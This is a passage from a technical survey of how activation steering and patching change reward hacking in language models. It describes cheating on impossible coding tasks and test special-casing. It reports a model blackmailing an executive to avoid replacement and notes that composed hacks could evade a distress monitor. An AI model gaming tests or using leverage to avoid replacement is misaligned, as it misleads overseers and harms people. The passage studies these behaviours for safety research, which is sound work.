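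Real turns are not independent. An agent that has rejected a hack may keep rejecting it, and some tasks offer many more opportunities to hack than others. These differences between tasks flatten the average curve, so the calculation shows how steep a curve could be but does not predict any particular curve.

### Reversal and breakdown

Steering a model towards hacking can make hacking rarer if it raises the logit of another output even more. Suppose a model chooses between an honest line, a hacking line and a meaningless string of punctuation, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. Each unit of steering adds 1 to the hack's logit and 2 to the punctuation's.

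| Strength | Honest line | Hack | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 raises the hack rate from 24% to 33%, but doubling it again returns the rate to where it began. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens show this rise and fall in their simplified model, and they observed it in real models too. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak first, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is still getting stronger and the text is still coherent.

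Very strong steering creates activations unlike those the model normally produces, and the text can become incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at five strengths on 313 harmful requests and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent. Few answers met both criteria at low strength, where the steering had little effect, or at high strength, where the output had degenerated. Counts of reward hacks would follow the same pattern, because a hack requires working code.

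Damage to the model also grows at its own rate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, a score for how badly the model predicts text. For small strengths they derive:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ c × strength²

The constant c depends on the model and the direction. The damage from a weak push grows with the square of its strength, so doubling the push does about four times the damage, although its effect on the target concept may only double. The proof assumes a model that already predicts its training data perfectly, so any change makes it worse. In experiments on a million tokens of web text, the damage followed the same U-shape around zero and levelled off at high strengths.

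*Steering Away From Shortcuts* shows how hard it can be to tell whether an intervention reduces hacking specifically or just damages the model. Subtracting a cheating direction only while the model processed the prompt lowered the cheating rate on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks from 7.8% to 3.8%, but it also lowered the rate of legitimate solutions from 23.3% to 12.6%. Both rates fell by about half, so general damage could explain the entire reduction in cheating. Subtracting the direction at every token lowered cheating to 1.0% and legitimate solutions to 13.5%. Damage is a less likely explanation for that result, but the two settings differ by only about three cases of cheating.

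### Activation plateaus and stable regions

Flat-then-abrupt curves can also arise inside the network, before the model computes any probabilities. Heimersheim and Mendel (*Interim research report*, 2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions without changing their length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They called this flat region around a real activation an activation plateau, and found none around artificial activations drawn at random.

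In the normalisation example, a push of 10 at right angles to an activation of norm 100 rotates it by 6°, a push of 50 by 27°, and a push of 100 by 45°. If that activation behaved like those in GPT-2 small, it would stay on the plateau after a random push of 10 or 50 but leave it after a push of 100.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one real activation to another. They took two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". With A and B standing for the two activations after the first layer, they ran the model on:

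A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1

For these prompts, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to that of the second. For two prompts with similar meanings, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, within which the output hardly varies.

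The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to the largest tested, at 7 billion parameters, while untrained models gave almost straight lines. Similar results had appeared in several other model families, but not in Gemma. If honest and hacking activations lie in different regions, moving an activation halfway from one region to the other might do nothing, while a slightly larger edit might change the outcome completely. A threshold found in a small model would also be a poor guide to the threshold in a larger one.

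*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the effect to the MLPs. The experiment, in GPT-2 Large, held the output of either the attention blocks or the MLPs constant while moving between two activations. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without normalisation, so they are a separate source of non-linearity from the one calculated above. They were also flatter when there were more layers between the edit and the measurement.

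An artificial activation may lack a plateau even if it resembles a real one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into candidate concepts. These had no plateaus like those around real activations. So a small push after replacing a real activation with an artificial one could have more effect than the same push on the original.

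Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that pushes towards another real activation affect the output more than random pushes do. A few months later, Heimersheim was less confident in that result because the choice of random baseline seemed to explain much of it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the question in six newer models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They measured how far they had to rotate an activation towards a concept such as wealth or gender before the output changed substantially, then did the same for mixtures of two concepts.

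An even mixture of two equally effective concept directions needed a larger rotation than either direction alone to produce the same effect. Mixtures of random directions did not, as expected if the model responded only to the overall size of a push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the difference with an exponent p, which is 2 when there is no difference and was about 2.3 for concepts. For an even mixture, an exponent of 2.3 means that the push has to be about 5% larger, measured by the sine of the angle, so the difference is real but small.

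Differences between single directions were much larger. By one measure, a push along the most responsive direction had about 70 times the effect of a push of equal length along the least responsive.

These experiments mostly changed one token in a short text. Steering an agent changes thousands of tokens, some near a boundary and others far from one, so the average effect may vary more smoothly with strength.

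### Steering Claude with "desperate" and "calm"

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions for emotions and measured how this affected reward hacking. They started with 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. They recorded the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, when the emotion should be apparent, and averaged it. The vector for "desperate" is:

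v(desperate) = average over the desperate stories − average over all emotions

To remove features unrelated to emotion, they found the main directions in which activations vary across neutral transcripts, enough to explain half of the variance, and subtracted these from every emotion vector. The resulting "desperate" vector raises the logits of "urgent" and "bankrupt". The "calm" vector raises the logit of "relax" and lowers that of "desperate", so the two vectors seem partly opposed.

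Sofroniew and colleagues do most of their analysis at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They give each steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average norm at that layer. If the average norm is 100, a strength of 0.5 means adding a vector of norm 50.

One experiment tested the model's preferences between 64 activities, adding a vector at a strength of 0.5 to several middle layers while the model read about half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Because the vector was added at several layers, the combined strength could be more than the stated 0.5. The test shows that the vectors affect choices, but it used only one strength, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with strength.

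To study reward hacking, Sofroniew and colleagues used coding tasks whose requirements no legitimate solution can meet. In one, Claude has to write a function that sums a list of numbers within a very short time limit. The test inputs share a mathematical property that allows a fast shortcut, but the shortcut fails on other lists. Activation along the "desperate" vector was low during Claude's first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

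Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes steering across a range of strengths on similar tasks. Adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Subtracting "calm" led to hacks with obvious outbursts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Two interventions can produce the same hack rate but very different transcripts, so a monitor that looks for signs of distress could miss the composed ones.

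In a different test, the effect of the "anger" vector reversed as its strength increased. An early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts across a set of such scenarios. Adding a moderate amount of the vector raised that rate. At high strength, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

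The model blackmailed less often under strong anger than under moderate anger, but it committed a different harmful act instead, much as it produced punctuation instead of the hack in the invented example. The lower blackmail rate is therefore not evidence that the model became safer. A falling hack rate at high strength is ambiguous in the same way until the researcher checks what the model does instead.

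A forum post, *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, describes a follow-up on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Steering along a combined direction for calm and confidence moved the cheating rate between 4% and 44% in its main scenario. A second direction, for whether an agent has permission to act, moved the rate by 18 points with one set of stories and 32 with another. The post reports about 15 points of noise from its judge model, so the 18-point change is weak evidence. These figures compare only the two ends of a range, so they don't show how the cheating rate changes in between.

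### Why one slope is not enough

Researchers often summarise the curve of effect against steering strength by its slope. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to the average effect at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. It also counts the prompts on which steering moves the model the wrong way, which an average can hide. Steering that prevents hacks on eight tasks and causes them on two has the same average effect as steering that prevents six and causes none, but only the first would be a reason to worry about deployment.

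*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) argues against comparing slopes between settings, because its measured curves are not linear. Suppose steering reaches half its full effect at a strength of 2 in chat and 4 in agents, with otherwise identical S-shaped curves. At a strength of 3, the effect is 73% in chat and 27% in agents, a ratio of 2.7. At a strength of 8, both are above 98% and the ratio is almost 1. Agents always need 2 more units of strength than chat to reach the same effect, so this horizontal distance between the curves is a more stable comparison.

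Behaviours in the same model can also respond differently to steering strength. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits in one model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths worsened performance, while high strengths produced a new, stable kind of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed what the model usually did, without replacing it with another action. A strength curve measured for a reward-hacking direction may therefore not hold for sycophancy.

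### Reporting strength

A sound report shows the effect across the full range of strengths, both positive and negative, with enough points to reveal a flat region or a peak. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* uses the largest strength before performance stops improving. This is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but reporting only that setting would leave out any reversal at higher strengths.

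Adding and subtracting the same direction also helps to separate the effect of what it represents from the effect of disturbing the model in general. If the direction represents hacking, the two should move the hack rate in opposite directions, at least while the rate has room to move both ways. In the comment on *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, adding the direction for automated grading led to more gaming on School of Reward Hacks than subtracting it did, by 10 points at a strength of 0.1 and 27 points at 0.3, so the gap grew almost in proportion to the strength.

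A random vector of the same length had a different effect in a scenario where the model can cause a man's death. The model caused the death in 66% of attempts at a strength of −0.1 and 72% at +0.1, but in 54% at −0.3 and 36% at +0.3. The larger strength lowered the rate with either sign, as one would expect if it was just disrupting the model.

Comparing steering strengths requires a common unit, and the norm of the activations at the steered layer is a convenient one. Multipliers can mislead because the vectors they scale differ in length. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the autonomy vector still worked at a multiplier of 3, while the deference vector caused a collapse. The deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so size alone could explain the difference, although *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* cites it as evidence that coherence depends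 on the direction of an intervention as well as its size.

Each strength also needs a capability measure, such as the share of original tasks solved, but a change in output format can distort this measure. In the forum post on automated grading, strong steering towards a human grader made Qwen3.6-27B less likely to put its answers to competition problems in the required box. The team therefore also checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the text.

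An experiment should test random directions of equal length alongside the chosen direction at every strength, because a control with no effect at 0.1 may have a large effect at 0.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also use a stricter control, which they make by randomly pairing activations from unrelated texts and averaging the differences. The resulting direction has the statistical properties of real activations but no shared concept. If a hacking direction outperforms these controls at every strength, its effect is much less likely to come from the size of the intervention.

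## Location: how results change with layer, component and token position

The same intervention can stop a model from hacking at one site and do nothing a few layers away. In *The Horcrux*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) report that layers 3 to 7 of their model are the most sensitive to interventions, and that small changes in location can lead to drastically different outcomes. They also report that weak interventions often change little, while stronger ones cause abrupt shifts.

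Sahoo and Junkin's model combines several small GPT-2-style transformers. A planner breaks a task into subgoals, a coordinator passes these on, and four executors carry them out. They trained the model on 1,000 samples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, and tested it on 50 others.

The evidence for the claim is one three-dimensional plot. Sahoo and Junkin do not say which activations they changed, what they changed them to or how they measured the effect, and they report no controls or error bars. They answer the conference checklist's question about statistical significance with "There is no need." Their configuration lists only layers 3, 6 and 9 for interventions, which would leave layers 4, 5 and 7 untested. It is also unclear which part of the model the layer numbers refer to, since the planner has 12 layers, the coordinator 8 and each executor 6.

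It is also unclear whether the model was hacking, because it did not score well on either reward. On the test samples, its proxy reward averaged −0.009 and its true reward averaged −0.005.

A second plot is laid out to show the risk of hacking in each layer over time, but Sahoo and Junkin calculate one value per time step from the model's overall results and copy it to every layer. The plot would therefore look the same at every depth whatever happened inside the network.

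They list ablating particular heads and groups of layers as future work, so the claim about layers 3 to 7 is still a hypothesis. Better experiments on other behaviours show that location matters, but also that some apparent differences between locations come from how researchers compare them.

### Where the information is at each layer

An intervention works only where the relevant information is present and later layers have yet to use it. In the `is_prime` example, suppose that a single head in layer 20 copies the test's expected value to the position where the model writes the special case. A researcher patches the whole residual stream at one position and one layer, using a run in which the test expects a different value:

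| Position of the patch | Patch at layer 10 | Patch at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| the expected value in the test | the special case changes | no effect |
| where the model writes the special case | no effect | the special case changes |

If the old position is patched at layer 10, the head has not yet read the expected value, so it copies the patched one. By layer 25, the head has already copied the original value, so patching the old position is too late to change what it copied. A researcher who tested only one position would conclude that the behaviour depends on early layers, or only on late ones, depending on the position they chose.

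In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern for facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", to make the answer "Seattle" less likely. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. This form of activation patching is called causal tracing.

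Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. A second important region was in the last layers, at the last token of the prompt.

At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, but attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations* (2023) describes a matching sequence, in which early layers gather information about the subject at its last token and attention heads later extract the answer from there. Sweeping only MLPs or only heads would have missed part of this process.

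### Directions that change with depth

The steering direction may also have to change from layer to layer. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge whether statements were true, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to lie. For each instruction and layer, they computed the direction from the average activation on false statements to the average on true ones.

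The two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, reached right angles in the middle layers, and were nearly opposite in the late layers. Adding the honest version to a lying model could therefore have opposite effects in early and late layers. The same rotation appeared when a model described an object's position from another person's viewpoint, so it is not specific to deception.

Yang and colleagues searched for the heads involved by copying average head outputs from lying runs into honest ones. Most heads had little or no effect on their own. Patching a handful of middle-layer heads together reproduced most of the change in the model's answers, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. The patches that changed the answers also produced the rotation. Yang and colleagues infer that the changed answers and the rotation have a common cause, but do not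 claim that the rotation makes the model lie.

At some layers, there may be no single direction to steer. In one family of sequence-continuation tasks in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a non-linear probe recovered the right answer from layer 5 with 91% accuracy. A linear readout could not recover it until layer 20, and then with only 60% accuracy. Adding a vector to the residual stream is a linear edit, so it might achieve little at layer 5 even though the information is there.

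### Differences caused by the size of the push

Some layers look sensitive only because the intervention changes their activations by a larger proportion. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, as each layer adds to it. A vector of norm 20 is 40% of the size of an activation of norm 50, but only 10% of the size of one of norm 200. If a researcher adds a vector of the same norm at every layer, the early layers get a much larger relative change. This alone could produce a peak in the early layers, such as the one that Sahoo and Junkin report.

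Researchers usually set the push as a fraction of each layer's norm so that strengths are comparable across layers, but other factors can undo this correction. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, scales each push by the layer's median norm. Its code then multiplies the push by 1 − layer/31, which is about a half at layer 15 and zero at layer 31. A sweep with this code would show no effect at layer 31, whatever that layer's role in the model.

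The choice of patching method can also sharpen a peak. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, but a much less noticeable one when they swapped in a similar subject instead. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

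Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring several neighbouring MLPs at once, another feature of the original method, gave a more pronounced peak than restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects. They do not claim that the results obtained with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks word replacement gave the sharper peak. But the apparent width and height of an important region clearly depend on the method.

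### Differences caused by chance

Sampling noise can make a map of sites look jagged even if every site is the same. Suppose that no intervention has any effect, and the model hacks in 27% of attempts throughout, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B without steering. A sweep of 60 layers at four strengths has 240 cells. With 60 attempts per cell, the standard error is:

√(0.27 × 0.73 / 60) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

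If 240 independent cells shared the same true hack rate, the highest would on average show a rate of about 43%, which is 16 points (about 2.8 standard errors) above the true rate, and the lowest would show about 12%. A researcher looking for ways to reduce hacking could pick the lowest cell and report that steering there cuts the rate by more than half. Neighbouring cells would differ by 6 or 7 points on average, so small changes of location would also seem to matter.

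*The Horcrux* uses a test set of 50 samples, which is small enough that noise could be this large. Sahoo and Junkin also divide the hacks into several categories of 0 to 25 samples each.

Searches for a good steering setting often use even fewer samples. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares two layers at five strengths, with five questions for each combination, then refines the strength at the layer that did better. This may be enough to find a setting that works, but it is poor evidence that one layer matters more than the other, because a single unusual answer could decide the comparison.

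### Steering several layers together

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, the UC San Diego thesis that steers a coding model away from cheating on ImpossibleBench, reports that the cheating direction is spread over many layers. Suppressing the cheating effectively required steering several of them at once. Sahoo and Junkin report the opposite, though the two results come from very different models and tasks.

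At least two things could explain why steering one layer was not enough. The model may represent cheating separately in many layers, so that changing one leaves the others intact. Alternatively, steering at one layer may be too weak. Steering four layers at the same strength adds up to four times as much in total, so a fair test would compare it with steering one layer at four times the strength.

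Later layers can also cancel the effect of steering at a single layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at one layer along a direction for happiness and used probes to follow the effect. The effect was visible at that layer but disappeared within a few layers, and the model's behaviour did not change. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. In that case, several layers were needed because the effect of steering one layer faded, which does not necessarily show where the model stores the concept.

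Steering several layers is not always necessary. Meek and colleagues eliminated successful hacks in Qwen3.5-27B by steering at layer 35 alone.

### Steering the prompt or the answer

Token position matters as much as depth. Meek and colleagues note that two standard steering methods already differ in this respect: activation addition (ActAdd) changes only prompt positions, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) changes every token after the prompt. The San Diego thesis compared steering the prompt alone with steering every token. On its 103 tasks, the reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of tasks:

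| Steering | Cheated | Solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (7.8%) | 24 (23.3%) |
| Prompt tokens only | 4 (3.8%) | 13 (12.6%) |
| Every token | 1 (1.0%) | 14 (13.5%) |

If both kinds of steering were equally effective, the five cases of cheating would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. The numbers of legitimate solutions, 13 and 14, are nearly the same.

On the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat, the order was reversed. Steering only the prompt eliminated cheating, but the model legitimately solved 31.3% of the tasks. When every token was steered, it cheated on 6.3% and legitimately solved 50%. These percentages fit a group of 16 tasks, with 5 and 8 solved and one case of cheating, so the two settings would differ in cheating by a single task.

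The thesis concludes that steering the prompt is sufficient, and suggests that whether the model cheats is determined mainly while it processes the prompt. The first conclusion is reasonable if the goal is to reduce cheating, although steering also reduces legitimate solutions, so the size of its specific effect on cheating is uncertain. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because every token the model generates can attend to the prompt, and steering the prompt therefore changes the information available throughout the answer. The computation that determines whether the model cheats could still happen much later, using that altered information.

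*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tested token position more directly by comparing steering of the prompt tokens with steering of only the response tokens, in models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Steering the prompt tokens gave better combinations of hack rate and accuracy. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking or reduce it.

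The same project then used the finding in training by penalizing changes in the model's token predictions on the prompt, but not on its answers. With this penalty, hack rates on three tasks stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better. This supports the view that how a model represents the task strongly affects whether it learns to hack.

A toy experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, was trained to add and subtract a series of numbers. Because of a planted bug, the reward checker also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model did not find this exploit at first. Once the prompt included the wrong value as a hint, along with an example of copying it, and the sums became longer, the model learned to copy the hint within about five training steps. Its accuracy fell from 64% to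 zero.

A probe that read the average activation over the generated tokens separated hacks from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. At the last token of the prompt, the AUC was 0.565, close to chance. The researchers concluded that the model decides during generation to copy the hint.

However, the prompt could still strongly influence hacking despite this result. When a model answers the same prompt several times, its activation at the last prompt token is identical each time, so a probe there can only detect that some prompts lead to more hacking than others. If the prompt activations gave the model a 60% chance of hacking on every problem, the probe would perform at chance, because the attempts would differ only through random sampling. Changing those activations could still reduce the hack rate to zero.

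The high AUC on the answers is also less informative than it looks. The hacked answers were only a few tokens long and consisted of the hinted number, so the probe was detecting a hack that had already happened. Simply comparing the answer with the hint identified every case.

Steering can also work without changing the prompt tokens, as it did when Meek and colleagues steered only the model's reasoning. An agent has more to respond to after the initial prompt than a model solving a short arithmetic problem, because the agent reads new error messages and test results as it works.

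### Why the easiest layer to read may not be the best to steer

Researchers often choose a layer by probe accuracy, as Meek and colleagues did. But the residual stream preserves what earlier layers have written, so *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a concept may be easy to read many layers after the model formed it. The paper therefore looks for the layer where the average probe score rises most steeply, which better indicates where the model is building the concept. Finding this rise involves no intervention, so it can suggest a layer but can't confirm that layer's effect.

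Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared reading and steering in three models that process text, sound and images. They fitted a direction for each emotion at every layer, added it to the activation at a fixed fraction of the activation's norm, and used a separate classifier to judge the emotion of the resulting text. For reading, they tested how well probes trained on one kind of input recognised emotions in another.

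| Model | Layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 27 is the last one in the Qwen model. Steering there can change the next token's logits directly, but no later layer can process the change. Steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering towards joy at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15.

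Wang and colleagues emphasise a larger difference, in which steering at four earlier layers together has about 26 times the effect of steering at layer 27. This comparison changes the number of layers as well as their location. With one layer each, the ratio is about 7, and it is still imprecise because the effect at layer 27 is close to zero. In the 30 prompts used for this comparison, the confidence interval for layer 18 also just included zero. A larger sweep with 100 generations per setting gave a similar result for joy, an increase of 0.19 at layer 18.

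Probe accuracy partly tracked the steering effect across layers, with correlations of 0.45 for Qwen, 0.55 for Phi-4 and 0.36 for MiniCPM. Wang and colleagues had set two tests in advance. All three models met the one requiring a gap of at least five layers between the peaks of the two measures, but none met the one requiring a correlation below 0.30. The evidence is weakest for MiniCPM, where steering four layers towards joy had no clear effect.

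Other measurements that take little compute may predict the best layer more accurately. Agrawal (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, proposes choosing the layer by how far apart the activations for two contrasting behaviours are, relative to their spread. However, one layer may not suit every task. *Where to Steer* (2026) argues that the best layer varies between inputs and selects it separately for each one. For reward hacking, interventions against special-casing a function and against editing a test file might work best at different layers, and averaging the results would hide this.

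### Finding a fact and changing it

A similar gap appeared earlier in research on editing facts. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in a model, then tested whether they could rewrite them at those locations. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one middle-layer MLP so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. They took the success of such edits as evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

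Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether edits work better where tracing finds a stronger effect. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for edits, but edits in that range still changed them. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the two were almost unrelated.

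The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason is that ROME nearly always succeeded, with average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little for harder kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

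Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up elsewhere. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact, while editing measures where a change can replace it. Steering at one layer could therefore prevent reward hacking even if the model's tendency to hack arises at another.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. Earlier researchers had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 heads, chosen by probe accuracy. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the chosen heads with random groups of 16. When they steered along a simple difference-of-means direction, the chosen heads worked much better, which seemed to be good evidence that those heads had a special role in truthfulness.

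Wang and Veitch then used optimisation to find the best edit for each group of heads. With these edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the effect of training weights throughout the model. They also tried 24 single heads, drawn at random. Five were as effective as the larger edits, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

This finding matters most for optimised steering vectors, such as the one Meek and colleagues used at layer 35. Optimisation can arrive at any vector that produces the desired output, so its success reveals little about what the model normally does at that site. Patching is more restricted because it inserts activations that the model computes itself. That may be why random heads had almost no effect in the patching experiment by Yang and colleagues.

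### Designing a fair sweep

A fair sweep has to vary the intervention site while keeping everything else as equal as possible. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du et al., 2024) defines the intervention points as every combination of layer, token position and component. A coding agent would have far too many of these to test, so a practical sweep might start with the residual stream at every fifth layer and three sets of tokens: the prompt, the model's output, and both.

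The researcher should fit a new direction at each layer, using the same data, and scale it to the norm of that layer's activations. The best layer can depend on the strength. In the Qwen model that Wang and colleagues studied, the best layer moved from 18 to 20 when they increased the strength from 8% to 12% of the norm. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares single layers, groups of layers and all layers on the same grid of strengths. It sets that grid using a group of middle layers, so the strengths may be too weak for a single layer and too strong for the whole network. It would be better to compare the largest reduction in hacking that each site allows while the share of original tasks solved stays above a fixed minimum.

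Every site also needs its own control, because a random change to the activations may disrupt the model more in some layers than in others. For steering, the control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. For patching heads, Wessel uses two controls. One patches random heads, and the other patches the chosen heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens. In a study of hacking, the second control could use activations from an honest run on another coding task. If that also prevented the hack, the heads would probably carry a general signal to behave honestly, and not just the correct value for one test.

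The researcher can search in two stages to avoid mistaking noise for a good site. In a model with 60 layers, the first stage might test 12 layers with three sets of tokens and two strengths, for a total of 72 combinations. At 60 attempts per combination, this takes 4,320 attempts, or about 350 million tokens if each attempt uses 80,000. By chance alone, the best of the 72 combinations could look about 14 points better than it is. In the second stage, the researcher would therefore retest the five best sites on new tasks, with 300 attempts per site and another 300 for a random direction at each site. This reduces the standard error to about 2.6 points for a hack rate of 27%. The researcher would then need to search individual heads and MLPs only in the layers around a confirmed site.

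Learning all the edits together is an alternative for short prompts. Stoehr and colleagues give each site a single number that strengthens or weakens its activation, and train these numbers to change the answer while altering as few sites as possible. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this takes 912 numbers with one site per layer and token, compared with almost 1.5 million for a steering vector at every site. The method needs two competing answer tokens, so it would suit a choice between True and False better than an agent's whole attempt at a task.

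The results should include the whole map with confidence intervals, along with the rates of honest submissions and solved originals. Repeating the sweep with new samples tests whether the peaks in a jagged landscape, such as the one in *The Horcrux*, are real, because real peaks should reappear at the same sites while those caused by noise will mostly move.

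## When a located component may be called the cause

Even if a head's effect on reward hacking holds up on new tasks and against random controls, this does not settle whether the head causes reward hacking, because "causes" can mean several things. Evidence for one meaning may provide little support for the others.

### Four claims about a component

Researchers who call a component a cause may be making any of these claims:

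- influence: changing the component changes how often the model hacks;
- necessity: the model does not hack without the component's usual contribution;
- sufficiency: giving the component the activation it has in a hacking run makes an honest run hack;
- mediation: when nobody intervenes, the component carries the effect of something in the prompt, such as lenient instructions, through to the hack.

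Influence is the easiest claim to support, because any edit can support it. Shih and colleagues' very long steering vectors had influence, for example, but the model may never use the same route without them.

A component can be necessary for hacking without being specific to it. Removing the token embeddings, for example, prevents hacking, but it also prevents everything else the model does. When two heads both contribute to hacking, one of them may be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. Patching in both directions can reveal this.

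Mediation concerns the values a component takes in ordinary runs, so activation patching can test it and steering usually can't. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that the change in output after a patch is an indirect effect, a term from statistics. To define it, take an impossible task with either strict or lenient instructions. Let Y(p, m) be the hack's lead over the honest token when the model reads prompt p and one head has the output it would have under prompt m:

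total effect = Y(lenient, lenient) − Y(strict, strict)

indirect effect = Y(strict, lenient) − Y(strict, strict)

direct effect = Y(lenient, strict) − Y(strict, strict)

Suppose the lead is −2 with strict instructions and 3 with lenient ones, so the total effect is 5. Copying the head's lenient output into the strict run raises the lead to 1. The indirect effect is therefore 3, so the head mediates 60% of the effect of the instructions. Copying the head's strict output into the lenient run lowers the lead to 0, which is still 2 above the strict run, so the direct effect is 2. The direct effect covers every route that avoids this head, including routes through other heads.

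The two effects add up to the total only when the routes work independently. Suppose the lead rises from −2 to 3 only if the head and another route both carry the lenient signal. Both effects are then 0, even though the rise depends on the head. Copying the head's output from the strict run into the lenient run would reveal this, because the lead would fall from 3 to −2.

### The flawed reward as the cause in training

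None of these claims explains why the model has a component that works this way. If the model learned to hack through reinforcement learning, the explanation is that training rewarded programs that passed the tests, whether or not they were correct. To test that explanation, a researcher would have to change the reward and train the model again.

The two kinds of cause, a component inside the model and the reward used to train it, can affect hacking differently. Wu and Tang removed a shortcut direction during training but left the flawed reward in place, and most of the hacking remained. Hacking almost disappeared when Beigi and colleagues corrected the reward, but it came back quickly once they restored the old one.

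A component can be the cause of a hack within one run while the reward is the cause of the model's tendency to hack. Removing the component gives little evidence about what further training on the same reward would produce.

### From an effect to a cause

The argument from a successful intervention to a causal claim about the component has four premises:

- the intervention changed only the intended thing;
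- the measured outcome was hacking;
- no other site would do as well;
- the result holds on other hacks.

There are serious objections to each, and most of the replies save the premise only by weakening the conclusion.

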